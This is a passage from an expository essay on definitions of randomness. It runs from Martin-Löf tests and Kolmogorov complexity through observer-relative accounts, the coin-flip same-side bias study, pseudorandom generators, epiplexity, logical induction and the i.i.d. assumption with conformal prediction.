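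- The sets are nested, so that U₁ contains U₂, U₂ contains U₃, and so on.
- The measure of U_k is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every U_k. If a sequence belongs to U₅, we have reason to reject the hypothesis of a fair coin at a significance level of about 3 per cent, and if it belongs to U₁₀, at about 0.1 per cent. For a sequence that fails the test, we have reason to reject the hypothesis at every significance level. The sequences that fail form a set of measure zero, since every U_k contains all of them and the measure of U_k tends to zero as k grows.

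For example, let U_k be the set of sequences with a 1 at each of the first k odd places. Each of these places has a 1 with probability 1/2, so the measure of U_k is exactly 2⁻ᵏ. The quarter's record has a 1 at place 1 and a 0 at place 3, so any continuation of it belongs to U₁ but not U₂, and so it passes. A sequence with a 1 at every odd place fails.

A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test. Almost every sequence does, because there are only countably many programs. The test "differ from x", which made the unrestricted definition empty, now requires a program that lists longer and longer initial segments of x, and for most sequences no such program exists. If a program can print x, then x fails the test and is rightly excluded.

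### One test that includes all the others

Martin-Löf proved that there is a single test that every sequence failing any test also fails. No algorithm can tell which programs satisfy the two conditions for a test, so we can't construct it by first picking out the programs that do. Instead, we run every program and add a string to its kth list only when doing so keeps the sets nested and the measure of the kth set at most 2⁻ᵏ. The result is always a test, and if the program was already a test, every string it lists is eventually added.

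Number the edited tests 1, 2, 3, … and let U_k combine the (k + 1)th set of test 1, the (k + 2)th set of test 2, the (k + 3)th set of test 3, and so on. The measure of U_k is at most

2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺³⁾ + … = 2⁻ᵏ.

If a sequence fails any one of the tests, it belongs to all the sets of that test and therefore to every U_k. Passing this universal test therefore means passing all tests. The construction works only because Martin-Löf's programs just have to list strings. Programs that also had to decide which strings are not on the list could not be edited in this way.

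The universal test also rejects Ville's sequences, in which the 1s never fall behind the 0s. The probability of this in n tosses of a fair coin is about √(2/(πn)), which tends to zero as n grows. For each k, a program can find an n that makes the probability at most 2⁻ᵏ and list all the strings of length n in which the 1s never fall behind. Two tosses are enough for k = 1, nine for k = 2, and about 670,000 for k = 10. These lists form a Martin-Löf test, and every sequence in which the 1s never fall behind fails it.

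The same argument applies beyond one-sided sequences. Martin-Löf observed that the laws of probability theory are effective, meaning that if a sequence violates one of them, an algorithm can gather ever stronger evidence against the sequence from longer and longer initial segments. According to Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, the phrase "with probability one" in theorems of probability theory can therefore be replaced by "for all Martin-Löf random sequences". These theorems include the law of large numbers, the law of the iterated logarithm, and the invariance of frequencies under Church's computable selection rules. Martin-Löf's definition thus answers Fréchet's complaint that collectives exclude too little, without requiring anyone to choose a list of laws.

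### The Levin-Schnorr theorem

Kolmogorov's idea for infinite sequences also works if it uses prefix complexity. The prefix complexity of x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program for x on a universal machine that accepts no program that extends another. Terwijn compares these programs to telephone numbers, which have the same property. Each program has to show where it ends, so its length no longer supplies extra information. If a machine reads coin tosses until they form a complete program, each program of length l turns up with probability 2⁻ˡ, and these probabilities add up to at most 1.

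Martingales need a similar adjustment. A martingale is computably enumerable if a program can produce rising estimates of the gambler's capital after each string that approach the true value, though nobody may ever know how close they are. For the fair-coin measure, the following conditions on an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … are equivalent:

- The sequence passes every Martin-Löf test.
- For some constant c, K(x₁…xₙ) ≥ n − c for every n.
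- No computably enumerable martingale has unbounded capital on the sequence.

Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently linked tests to complexity in 1973, using modified versions of complexity other than prefix complexity. Chaitin stated the result for prefix complexity in 1975 and credited Schnorr with the proof. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) also credits Schnorr with the equivalence between tests and martingales.

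Adding up probabilities links Martin-Löf tests to complexity. Let U_k be the set of sequences with an opening s that is compressible by more than k bits. If s has length n, then 2⁻ⁿ is less than 2⁻ᵏ times 2 to the power −K(s). Summing over all such s shows that U_k has measure less than 2⁻ᵏ. An algorithm can list these strings by running all programs in parallel and recording each string when a short enough program outputs it. The sets therefore form a Martin-Löf test, and a sequence that passes it has incompressible openings.

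Conversely, suppose a sequence fails some test. If we choose the strings that define the set numbered 2k so that none continues another, their total probability is at most 2⁻²ᵏ. If we give each string a program k bits shorter than itself, the total probability of the programs is at most 2ᵏ × 2⁻²ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ. These totals add up to at most 1 over k = 1, 2, 3, …, so we can choose programs of these lengths so that none continues another. For each k, the sequence begins with one of the strings, so it has an opening that can be compressed by k bits, apart from a constant.

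Ville's betting strategy, in which the gambler's capital equals the fraction of continuations that lie in a given set, can be used to turn a Martin-Löf test into a martingale. If the capital is the sum of these fractions for U₁, U₂, U₃, …, it starts at 1 or less. It grows without limit on a sequence that fails the test, because each fraction eventually reaches 1. Conversely, a gambler who starts with one unit and bets at fair odds has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ of ever reaching 2ᵏ units, so the strings at which a computably enumerable martingale exceeds 2ᵏ give the kth list of a Martin-Löf test.

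A mathematician can define a random sequence even though no program can print one. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal prefix machine ever stops when it gets its program from coin tosses. The binary digits of Ω are Martin-Löf random. The first n digits are enough to work out whether each program of up to n bits ever stops, although Vitányi notes that the calculation would take an unrealistic amount of time.

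### The Martin-Löf-Chaitin thesis

The three conditions in the theorem express different ideas of randomness. Passing all tests means that a sequence is typical, having incompressible openings means that it has no pattern, and defeating all martingales means that it is unpredictable. In the 1930s a similar agreement persuaded logicians that they had found the right definition of computability. Turing machines, recursive functions and several other proposals all defined the same class of functions. The Church-Turing thesis is that this class contains exactly the functions that a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. Nearly everyone accepts the thesis, but it is not a theorem, because "following a fixed procedure" is an informal idea.

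In 1993 Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed the Martin-Löf-Chaitin thesis, that Martin-Löf's definition captures the intuitive notion of a random sequence. If he was right, "random" names a single property, at least once the measure is fixed. Some authors use Martin-Löf random sequences as von Mises used collectives. In *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness*, Tadaki (2016) proposes the thesis that endlessly repeated trials produce a Martin-Löf random sequence for the measure that describes them. He reports that Martin-Löf regarded such sequences as exactly the collectives that von Mises had wanted to define.

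The randomness of a physical process may not fit a definition based on computation. Vitányi raises this doubt about quantum mechanics, whose outcomes might satisfy stricter criteria than any algorithm can test. In the simpler case of the copied coin from the last section, each coin's record may pass every algorithmic test on its own, even though the two records are identical.

Levin replies that any set of measure zero, however complicated, contains only sequences of two kinds. Some fail an algorithmic test, and the rest share an infinite amount of information with one particular sequence, which depends on the set. So a sequence that passes every algorithmic test can violate a law of probability only if it shares infinite information with such a sequence. Levin postulates that physical processes share almost no information with sequences that mathematicians can define but not compute. If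 the postulate is true, computability is a reasonable place to stop for a single record. Levin compares the postulate to Church's thesis and says that it can't be proved. It also doesn't cover information shared between one physical record and another, which is the problem with the copied coin.

The analogy with computability is weaker than it looks. Antony Eagle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the standard definition of computability has no serious competitor, while randomness has serious competing definitions. Some philosophers define randomness by what an observer can predict and others by indeterminism, and their definitions can be just as rigorous. Definitions that concern only the sequence are also sensitive to small changes. Franklin and Porter (2020) observe in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* that changing a technical detail of Martin-Löf's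 definition often defines a different class of sequences. By contrast, giving a Turing machine a second tape does not change what it can compute.

Porter (2016), in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness*, argues from calculus. A sequence of 0s and 1s is also the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. By a classical theorem, a function that never decreases has a derivative at almost every point, and so does any function of bounded variation, meaning one whose total rise and fall is finite. The points at which every computable function of bounded variation has a derivative are exactly the Martin-Löf random points. If we consider only computable functions that never decrease, we get the computably random points instead, those on which no computable martingale has unbounded capital. Schnorr had already proved that this second class is strictly larger. Both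 are classes of typical points, and neither is clearly more natural.

Porter concludes that no definition can capture every important class of typical points, and that mathematicians should stop judging definitions by a supposed intuitive notion. Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, accepts that the agreement between definitions is the same kind of evidence as that for the Church-Turing thesis, but thinks a consensus is unlikely. Martin-Löf randomness does not always do better than rival definitions at guaranteeing the properties one would want random sequences to have. For example, one would want a random sequence to be of little use for computation, but Ω, which is Martin-Löf random, does not have this property.

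The history of the Levin-Schnorr theorem also counts against the thesis. The three ideas did not agree in their simplest forms. With ordinary complexity, no infinite sequence is random, and with computable martingales, too many are. Mathematicians changed the definitions of complexity and martingales until they matched the tests. There are good independent reasons for these changes, especially the one to complexity, so the agreement is still impressive. In the case of computability, by contrast, people arrived at the same class without trying to match each other's definitions. Eagle takes a sensible middle position and uses Martin-Löf's definition as a representative of the algorithmic approach, since it agrees with its plausible rivals about almost every sequence.

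### What nobody can compute or prove

A drawback of this definition is that no program can compute C(x) for every string x. If one could, another program could go through all strings in order, compute their complexities and print the first one with a complexity of at least 1,000,000. This program would need to contain the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits, and a fixed set of instructions, which might take a few thousand. A program of a few thousand bits would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the instructions are too long for this, a larger number gives the same contradiction.

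If a string is compressible, a search through all shorter programs will eventually find one that prints it, but if it is incompressible, some of those programs may run forever without printing anything, and no general method can tell whether they will stop. File compressors can therefore give only upper bounds on complexity. Terwijn describes a method that uses these bounds to estimate how much information two files share. It has sorted pieces of music by composer and languages by family without any expert knowledge.

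Mathematical proof does not remove the difficulty. By Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, every formal system that proves only true statements about complexity has a limit L, and the system cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than L. The argument is the same as before, but with a search through proofs. A program can go through the system's proofs until it finds one that some string has complexity greater than L, and then print that string. Suppose the axioms and the search instructions take 10,000 bits. If L is 10,020, writing it down takes another 14 bits, so the whole program takes 10,014 bits. It would print a string that no program shorter than 10,021 bits can print, which is impossible. The system therefore contains no such proof.

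Each system can therefore prove at most finitely many strings incompressible, although incompressible strings exist at every length. More than 1,023 in every 1,024 strings of a million digits have a complexity of at least 999,990, but the system in this example can't prove this for any of them. Vitányi credits this type of argument to Janis Barzdins as well as Chaitin. Terwijn warns that Chaitin also drew dubious philosophical conclusions from it, which van Lambalgen and others have refuted.

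An auditor can therefore expose a crooked lottery by publishing a short program that prints its results, but the director of an honest lottery cannot prove from a long record that no such program exists. The director's best defence is to show how the draws were made. If the auditor accepts that they were equivalent to tosses of a fair coin, then almost certainly no program more than a few bits shorter than the record can print it. This conclusion assumes that the process was random, which a definition of random sequences was meant to avoid assuming.

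## Randomness relative to what an observer knows and can compute

People who buy lottery tickets need to know that nobody can predict the next draw, but they don't need a proof that no short program prints the winning numbers. Several statisticians and philosophers treat randomness as unpredictability for a particular person, so whether an event is random depends on what that person knows. Cryptographers use a similar definition that limits the observer's computing time instead of their knowledge.

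### Recognisable subsets

The statistician Ronald Fisher gave an account of this kind in a lecture in November 1957. *The Nature of Probability* (Fisher, 1958) lists three requirements for a correct statement of probability. There must be a reference set in which one can measure a proportion, the case must belong to that set, and anyone making the statement must be unable to recognise a relevant subset. A subset is relevant if its proportion differs from that of the whole set, and recognisable if one can tell whether the case belongs to it before seeing the outcome.

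One of his examples is a birth in the days before anyone could tell a child's sex in advance. A registrar whose records show that 51 per cent of births are boys will give 0.51 as the probability of a boy. If the records also show a higher proportion of boys among first births, the registrar must ask whether this is a first birth and, if it is, use first births instead of all births as the reference set.

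Another example is a gambler who has bet that a die will show an ace (a 1). The gambler can recognise throws made on a Friday, but as far as anyone knows they produce aces as often as other throws. Throws that give an odd number are a relevant subset, since a third of them are aces, but dice makers take care that nobody can recognise these throws in advance. The gambler might hire a clairvoyant, who gives a nudge when an ace is coming. If a third of the throws with a nudge are aces, the probability of an ace on such a throw is 1/3 for this gambler but still 1/6 for players who don't notice the nudge.

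The nudge works like one of von Mises's selection rules. Von Mises wanted people to agree on the rules a problem requires, whereas for Fisher the rules are whichever ones the person making the statement can use. Fisher called his third requirement a "postulate of ignorance" and contrasted it with deduction. A theorem that follows from three axioms still follows when somebody adds a fourth, but a probability can change with every new piece of information, so it is correct only if the person stating it has used everything relevant that they know.

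### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many reference classes, and the frequency often differs between them, which creates the reference class problem. Fisher's rule is to keep narrowing the class as far as the data allow. This works well until two classes overlap and there are no data on the cases in both. Suppose an insurer's records show that 10 per cent of drivers under 25 make a claim in a given year, and 3 per cent of drivers in one village do. A new customer is 22 and lives in the village, and the insurer has no records on young drivers there. Both classes are relevant and recognisable, neither contains the other, and they give different probabilities that the customer will make a claim.

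The philosopher Henry Kyburg made this problem central to his theory of probability. He wrote that randomness is "relative to our body of knowledge". Roughly, a driver is a random member of a class with respect to claims if nothing the insurer knows gives a reason to use the frequency in a different class. Kyburg published a full system in 1974. In *The Reference Class*, Kyburg (1983) admits that people discussing applications of that system found it hard to be sure they had the right class, and he offers a revised framework for choosing one.

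In *Kyburg on Random Designators* (1983), Isaac Levi argues instead for using the most specific description that one knows to be true of the trial. If Levi tosses a coin in room 728 of Philosophy Hall, the relevant chance is that of heads when Levi tosses that coin in that room at that time. Nobody has a frequency for such tosses. To use the frequency for coins in general, one must first know that the room and the person tossing make no difference. Kyburg requires only that one not know of any difference. His rule therefore gives an answer more often than Levi's, but with less protection against differences that nobody has looked for. Neither rule gives the insurer a single number for the young driver in the village.

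### Homogeneous reference classes

The philosopher Wesley Salmon disliked making randomness depend on a state of knowledge, which he called "highly ephemeral". In *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes* (1977), he calls a class homogeneous for an attribute if no property divides it into subclasses in which the attribute has different probabilities. The class is objectively homogeneous if nobody could divide it this way even in principle.

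This definition must limit which properties can divide the class, just as von Mises had to limit selection rules, because otherwise the attribute itself would always divide it. Salmon allows two kinds of division. The first uses algorithms, so the sequence of outcomes must be random in Church's sense or, better, Martin-Löf's. The second uses events that precede the outcome. Suppose an expert and a beginner shoot at the same target in an irregular order. The sequence of hits and misses may pass every algorithmic test, but the class of shots is not homogeneous, because the expert hits the bull's-eye more often, and who took each shot is settled before it reaches the target.

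Some properties of earlier events depend on what happens later. Suppose a daily newspaper reports each fatal accident the day after it happens. The issue published the day before an accident has the property of being dated two days earlier than an issue that reports one. This property picks out the days with accidents, but nobody can tell which issues have it until the accidents have happened. Salmon excludes such properties by requiring that the earlier event would have a definite classification even if the later events had never occurred.

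By this standard, coin tosses are not homogeneous, because the motion of a coin just before it lands reveals the result. The same is true of a slowing roulette wheel. Salmon's best candidate for homogeneity is radioactive decay. As far as physicists know, no property of a uranium-238 atom makes it more likely than other uranium-238 atoms to decay in the next hour. If that is right, these atoms form an objectively homogeneous class, and some physical laws are irreducibly statistical. Salmon's definition gives this last claim a clear meaning, which was his purpose. But it doesn't help the insurer, because no class of drivers is likely to be homogeneous in his sense.

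### Randomness as unpredictability

Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, makes randomness depend on a predictor and the theory that the predictor uses. An event E is random for them if the current evidence leaves its probability where the theory alone had put it:

P(E given the theory and the evidence) = P(E given the theory).

A process is random if all its outcomes are random. Tosses of a fair coin are random because earlier results don't change the probability of heads. The weather isn't random from one day to the next, since a fine day makes another fine day more likely, but it may be random over a longer period. So an event can be random for a forecaster today and stop being random as its date approaches.

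Predictors have limited instruments, limited computing power and theories that leave out detail. Any of these limits can make an event random for them, even if earlier conditions determine it completely. In a chaotic system, for example, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every minute, a measurement accurate to one part in 1,000 is no use for predicting the system after about ten minutes, and a measurement 1,000 times more accurate adds only another ten minutes. Eagle therefore thinks it is a mistake to equate randomness with indeterminism.

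In a thought experiment of Fisher's, a woman says she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea. The experimenters give her eight cups, four of them with the milk first. The order must be random for her, or she could do well without tasting anything, but it can't be random for the experimenters, who need to know it to mark her answers.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson suggested a harder case to Eagle, in which a weak chess player can't predict a much stronger opponent's moves, although the moves are clearly not random. Eagle replies that the relevant predictor is usually a community, not a single person, and that the opponent belongs to the same community and can predict the moves. This reply fits badly with the tea experiment, because the woman and the experimenters presumably also belong to one community, yet what matters is that she personally can't predict the order.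 It seems better to let whoever uses the definition specify the predictor, which may be one person in an experiment and a whole profession in a scientific theory.

### Coins that land on the side they started from

In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery published a physical model of a coin toss. Coins wobble as they spin, which keeps the starting side facing up for slightly more than half the flight. The model predicted that a coin would land on its starting side about 51 per cent of the time. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction with 350,757 flips by 48 people, who used 44 kinds of coin and filmed themselves.

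Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.01 per cent. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.77 per cent. In this many tosses of a fair coin, the standard deviation of the number of heads is about 296. Heads exceeded half the tosses by only about 42, but same-side landings exceeded half by about 2,700, over nine standard deviations.

The probability of heads is 1/2 for someone who must call a flip without seeing the coin, and about 0.508 for someone who sees heads facing up before the flip. At that rate, a bettor who always backs the starting side would gain about 15 dollars on average from 1,000 one-dollar bets. Bartoš and colleagues put the gain at 19 dollars, close to what their estimate of 51 per cent for a typical person implies. A casino would make 27 dollars on comparable bets at a single-zero roulette wheel.

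Someone given the results without the starting sides can detect the bias only if the results are in order. To make recording easier, people started each flip from the side on which the previous one had landed, and chose a new starting side only about once every hundred flips. The previous result therefore nearly always matches the starting side, so a bettor could back whatever came up last. The bias makes the ordered record compressible by about 60 bits out of 350,757, not counting the bits needed to describe the rule. If people had drawn lots for the starting side before every flip, the ordered results would have been just like tosses of a fair coin, and only someone who also had the list of starting sides could have found the bias.

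Flips that start with heads up are not a homogeneous class either. One participant's coins landed on the starting side in 1,682 of 2,800 flips, or 60 per cent, while another's did so in 7,458 of 15,012, or 49.7 per cent. The estimated same-side rate also fell from 51.5 per cent at the start to almost 50 per cent after around 10,000 flips, apparently with practice, though fatigue or waning attention could also explain the decline. Knowing who is flipping and how many flips they have already made can therefore improve a bettor's odds, which supports Levi's decision to include the tosser's name.

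The accounts disagree about tosses made before anyone suspected the bias. For Kyburg, such a toss could be random relative to the knowledge of the time, even if everybody could see the starting side. Fisher would probably have agreed, since he dismissed throws on a Friday because nobody knew of any difference. For Salmon, coin tosses were never homogeneous. Eagle judges randomness by the best theory suited to the predictors, whether or not they have thought of it, so on his account people who called these tosses random made a reasonable mistake. His verdict best fits the practice of betting, since a gambler who had noticed the pattern in 1950 could have won money from people who were sure that the starting side didn't matter.

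### Pseudorandom generators

Cryptographers study observers who have the information needed for a prediction but too little time to use it. Let G be a generator that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of m bits. A distinguisher D is a program that reads m bits and answers 1 or 0, where 1 means "this came from the generator". Its advantage is

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|,

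where s is a random seed and u is a string of m fair coin tosses. An advantage of 0 means that D answers 1 equally often for both sources, so its answers are useless for telling them apart.

Suppose G writes a 100-bit seed twice. Each half is perfectly random by itself. But a program that outputs 1 exactly when the two halves match always outputs 1 for G, and outputs 1 for 200 coin tosses with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so its advantage is almost 1.

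A generator is pseudorandom if every distinguisher that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of k, such as k³. An advantage is negligible if, as k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on. Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao developed these ideas in 1982. Pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers conjecture that they exist.

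The definition implies that a secure generator can replace coin tosses in any fast program, as long as a fast program can also measure the results that matter. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* illustrates this with quicksort, a sorting program that makes random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably slower with pseudorandom bits than with coin tosses, timing it would tell the two apart, so the generator would not be pseudorandom.

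Yao proved that this definition is equivalent to requiring that no polynomial-time program, given the first bits of the output, can guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time. One direction is easy, because if a program can predict some bit with probability 1/2 + δ, we can check whether its prediction is right and so distinguish the generator from coin tosses with advantage δ.

For the other direction, suppose the probability that D answers 1 is higher by e on the generator's output than on coin tosses. Let Hᵢ be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other m − i bits are coin tosses, and let pᵢ be the probability that D answers 1 on Hᵢ. H₀ is all coin tosses and Hₘ is all generator output, so pₘ − p₀ = e. Each of the m steps from H₀ to Hₘ replaces one coin toss with a generated bit. The m changes in probability add up to e, so at least one of them, pᵢ −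 pᵢ₋₁, is at least e/m.

This gives a way to predict the ith bit. Take the first i − 1 bits from the generator, guess the next bit by tossing a coin, fill the remaining places with more tosses, and run D. If D answers 1, keep the guess, and otherwise switch to the opposite bit. If the guess was right, the string is distributed like Hᵢ, so D answers 1 with probability pᵢ. Let q be the probability that D answers 1 if the guess was wrong. The prediction is then right with probability

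½pᵢ + ½(1 − q).

A coin toss is right half the time, so pᵢ₋₁ = ½pᵢ + ½q. Substituting for q turns the probability of a correct prediction into

½ + pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ ≥ ½ + e/m.

A test with an advantage of 0.1 on strings of 1,000 bits thus yields a program that predicts one of the bits with probability at least 0.5001. This edge is small, but it is negligible only if e is, because m is at most a fixed power of k. Von Mises's principle of the excluded gambling system therefore has an exact counterpart for gamblers with limited computing time. Forecasting researchers have adapted distinguishers to judge probabilities, an approach called outcome indistinguishability.

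### A million bits from a short seed

Suppose a secure generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits. A program containing the seed and the generator can print the string, and it might be a few thousand bits long. The string's Kolmogorov complexity would then be at most a few thousand bits, and its randomness deficiency for a fair coin would be more than 990,000 bits, so very few strings of this length are less random by that measure.

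A distinguisher could exploit this by trying all the seeds, but even at a billion billion seeds per second that would take about 11 trillion years. If the generator is secure, no feasible test does much better than guessing.

The two conclusions are compatible, partly because Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a single string, while pseudorandomness is a property of a generator with a random seed. No single string can be pseudorandom in this sense, because for any string there is a fast program that recognises exactly that string. If a user publishes the seed, the string stays the same but everybody can predict it.

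A generator can also pass many tests without being secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the Mersenne Twister, a popular generator whose output doesn't repeat until after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps. It works well in most scientific simulations, but anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs of its standard 32-bit version can work out its internal state and predict all the rest. It is good enough for a physicist who needs unbiased averages, but a casino that relied on it could lose a lot of money.

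### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Marc Finzi and colleagues use a limit on computation to separate what an observer can learn from what will go on looking random. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, they consider a random string X and an observer with a time limit T. The observer describes X in two parts. The first is a model P, a program that can calculate the probability of any string within the time limit and also draw samples. The second specifies the string in a code that gives shorter descriptions to strings that P makes more probable. The expected total length in bits is

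|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over the possible values of X. Let P* be the model that makes this total smallest. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, short for epistemic complexity, and the second term for P* is its time-bounded entropy.

For a million fair coin tosses, the time-bounded entropy is a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero, because "all strings are equally likely" is a very short model. For a string that is equally likely to be 0101… or 1010…, both quantities are small. Data with high epiplexity contain patterns that require a long program to describe but that the observer can find and use in the available time.

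One of their theorems applies these measures to pseudorandom generators. Suppose that G turns k bits into m bits and that no polynomial-time test has an advantage of more than ε. Then for observers limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy of the output is more than

m − 2 − mε,

and the epiplexity is at most a constant plus mε. By contrast, the ordinary entropy of the output, which ignores computing time, is at most k bits, since the seed determines everything. To such an observer, the output of a secure generator is almost all noise, with nearly nothing to learn.

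A counting argument explains the first bound. Under any model, fewer than one string in 2ᵈ can have a code more than d bits shorter than the string. If a fast model gave the generator's output such short codes much more often than that, code length would be a good test for distinguishing the output from coin tosses. So the output gets such a code with probability at most 2⁻ᵈ + ε. Summing this bound over d = 0, 1, 2, …, m − 1 shows that the average saving is less than 2 + mε bits.

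They also trained language models to predict the behaviour of elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained the models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so the inverted pattern moves one cell to the right at each step. The models learned this quickly, and the estimated entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30 the models made no progress, so the estimated entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was close to zero. With rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and both measures were substantial.

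The first row completely determines the last in all three cases, so missing information can't explain the differences. A limit on computing time can't fully explain them either, because an ordinary program can compute the final row under rule 30 by updating 64 cells 48 times. That takes only 3,072 simple operations, far less work than training a language model. The final rows were random relative to the models that Finzi and colleagues trained, but a programmer who knew the rule could have predicted every cell. The researchers' definition allows any program within the time limit, while their estimates depend on which programs training can find.

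### Mathematical facts that look random

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues apply a similar idea to mathematical statements whose truth is already determined. For example, the definition of π determines whether some very distant decimal digit is a 7, but someone who has to bet before anybody could finish the calculation would reasonably give it a probability of 1/10.

*Logical Induction* describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. Each probability is the current price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence turns out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no trader who follows an efficient program can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. The traders have the same role as Ville's gambler, except that they bet on mathematical sentences.

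The definition of a pseudorandom sequence of sentences uses weightings. A weighting gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers must have an infinite sum. A sequence of sentences, each of which can be proved or refuted, is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted proportion of true sentences tends to p under every weighting that an efficient program can produce, including programs that use the prices. A weighting whose values are all 0 or 1 selects some of the sentences, so the definition is very close to von Mises's second condition, with efficient programs in place of the rules that people agree on.

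They prove that if an efficient program can list the sentences and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. Suppose instead that the price was above p + 0.01 on infinitely many days. A trader could sell shares on those days, waiting for earlier bets to settle so that it never risked too much at once. About a fraction p of the sentences sold would turn out to be true, so the trader would make at least about a cent per share on average and could go on doing so forever, which the algorithm's prices make impossible.

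Suppose the nth sentence says that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit by day n. If the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, the prices tend to ten cents. Once the algorithm proves or refutes a sentence, the price of that sentence moves towards one dollar or zero. The theorem concerns only the limit, so it doesn't guarantee a price close to ten cents on any particular day.

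### Ignorance and the sequence

One objection is that all these definitions describe an observer's ignorance rather than the sequence. Publishing a seed doesn't change the string, and a fact about π can't be more random for a slow computer than for a fast one. Eagle considers an extreme version in which nothing might be random for a god who could calculate everything, while almost everything would be random for a fungus.

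He replies that randomness in his sense is a relation, and that whether it holds is a matter of fact. Once we specify how precisely the predictors can measure, how much they can compute and which theory they use, whether they can predict an event doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The coin study supports him, since coins favoured their starting side before anyone had measured the effect. The claim that a generator is secure also goes well beyond admitting ignorance, because it covers every program that runs within the limit, including those nobody has written, and it can be false even if every expert believes it.

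Eagle also rejects a sharp division between genuine randomness and the kind that people design to pass chosen tests. A designed sequence that plays the role of a random one in a theory supports the same statistical inferences, so he sees no reason not to call it random. That seems right for sampling and simulation, where the user can say which patterns would do harm, but it is less convincing for physics. Salmon wanted to know whether anything that happens before a uranium atom decays makes a difference to when it decays. If many predictors have failed to find such a thing, that is evidence that there isn't one, but not proof, because a better predictor might still succeed.

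## Independent and exchangeable data as the standard assumption

Physicists who count radioactive decays don't wait for proof that no better predictor exists. They assume that the atoms decay independently, each with the same probability of decaying in the next hour, and calculate from there. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers treat most data in a similar way, and many of them use "random" simply to mean i.i.d. Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, calls this assumption the hypothesis of randomness. It holds if there is a distribution Q such that every sequence of observations has probability

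P(z₁, z₂, …, z_N) = Q(z₁) × Q(z₂) × … × Q(z_N).

The hypothesis leaves Q open, so to reject it one must reject every possible Q.

### What the assumption buys

The law of large numbers is easy to prove for i.i.d. data. Let p be the probability of a 1 in each of n observations. Each observation has variance p(1 − p), and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the proportion of 1s has standard deviation

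√(p(1 − p)/n).

This tends to zero as n grows, so large departures from p become very unlikely. Freedman (1995), in *Issues in the Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of John Kerrich, a South African mathematician whom the Germans interned during the Second World War. Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. For a fair coin the standard deviation of the number of heads is 50, so his result is well within the expected range.

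The assumption also gives error bounds for learned predictors, even when nobody understands how a predictor reaches its answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a simple method called split conformal prediction. Suppose an estate agent has records of 198 house sales and wants to give each new house a price range that contains its sale price 90 per cent of the time.

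1. Use 99 of the sales to fit any model that predicts prices.
2. For each of the other 99 sales, calculate how far the prediction was from the actual price.
3. Sort these 99 errors and call the 90th smallest q.
4. For a new house, give the range from q below the model's prediction to q above it.

The new house's error and the 99 sorted errors make 100 numbers, and none of these 100 houses was used to fit the model. If the sales are i.i.d., the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case it is no greater than q. A bad model makes q large and the ranges wide, but they still contain the price at least 90 per cent of the time. This is an average over all houses, so the ranges could fail more often for mansions if they fail less often for flats.

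### Random sampling and random assignment

A pollster can make the assumption true by design. Suppose a computer draws 1,000 names from a list of a million voters, choosing each time from the whole list with equal chances. The answers are then i.i.d., even if neighbours always vote alike, and the standard deviation of the sample proportion is at most 1.6 percentage points. The pollster needs to know how the computer draws names, but not how voters influence one another. However, Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, estimate that such a sample from the whole US population would cost several billion dollars, because it would require a census first.

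Experimenters use lotteries to assign treatments. In Fisher's tea experiment, a lottery can decide which four of the eight cups get the milk first. There are 70 ways to choose the four cups, so a woman who is only guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of identifying all of them. This calculation doesn't assume i.i.d. data, and the order of the cups isn't i.i.d., because if the first four cups all have the milk first, none of the other four can. Berk and Freedman make the same point about an experiment that treats 500 of 1,000 subjects. The treatment and control groups depend on each other, since nobody can be in both. The lottery only guarantees that every choice of 500 subjects is equally likely.

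### Data that nobody drew at random

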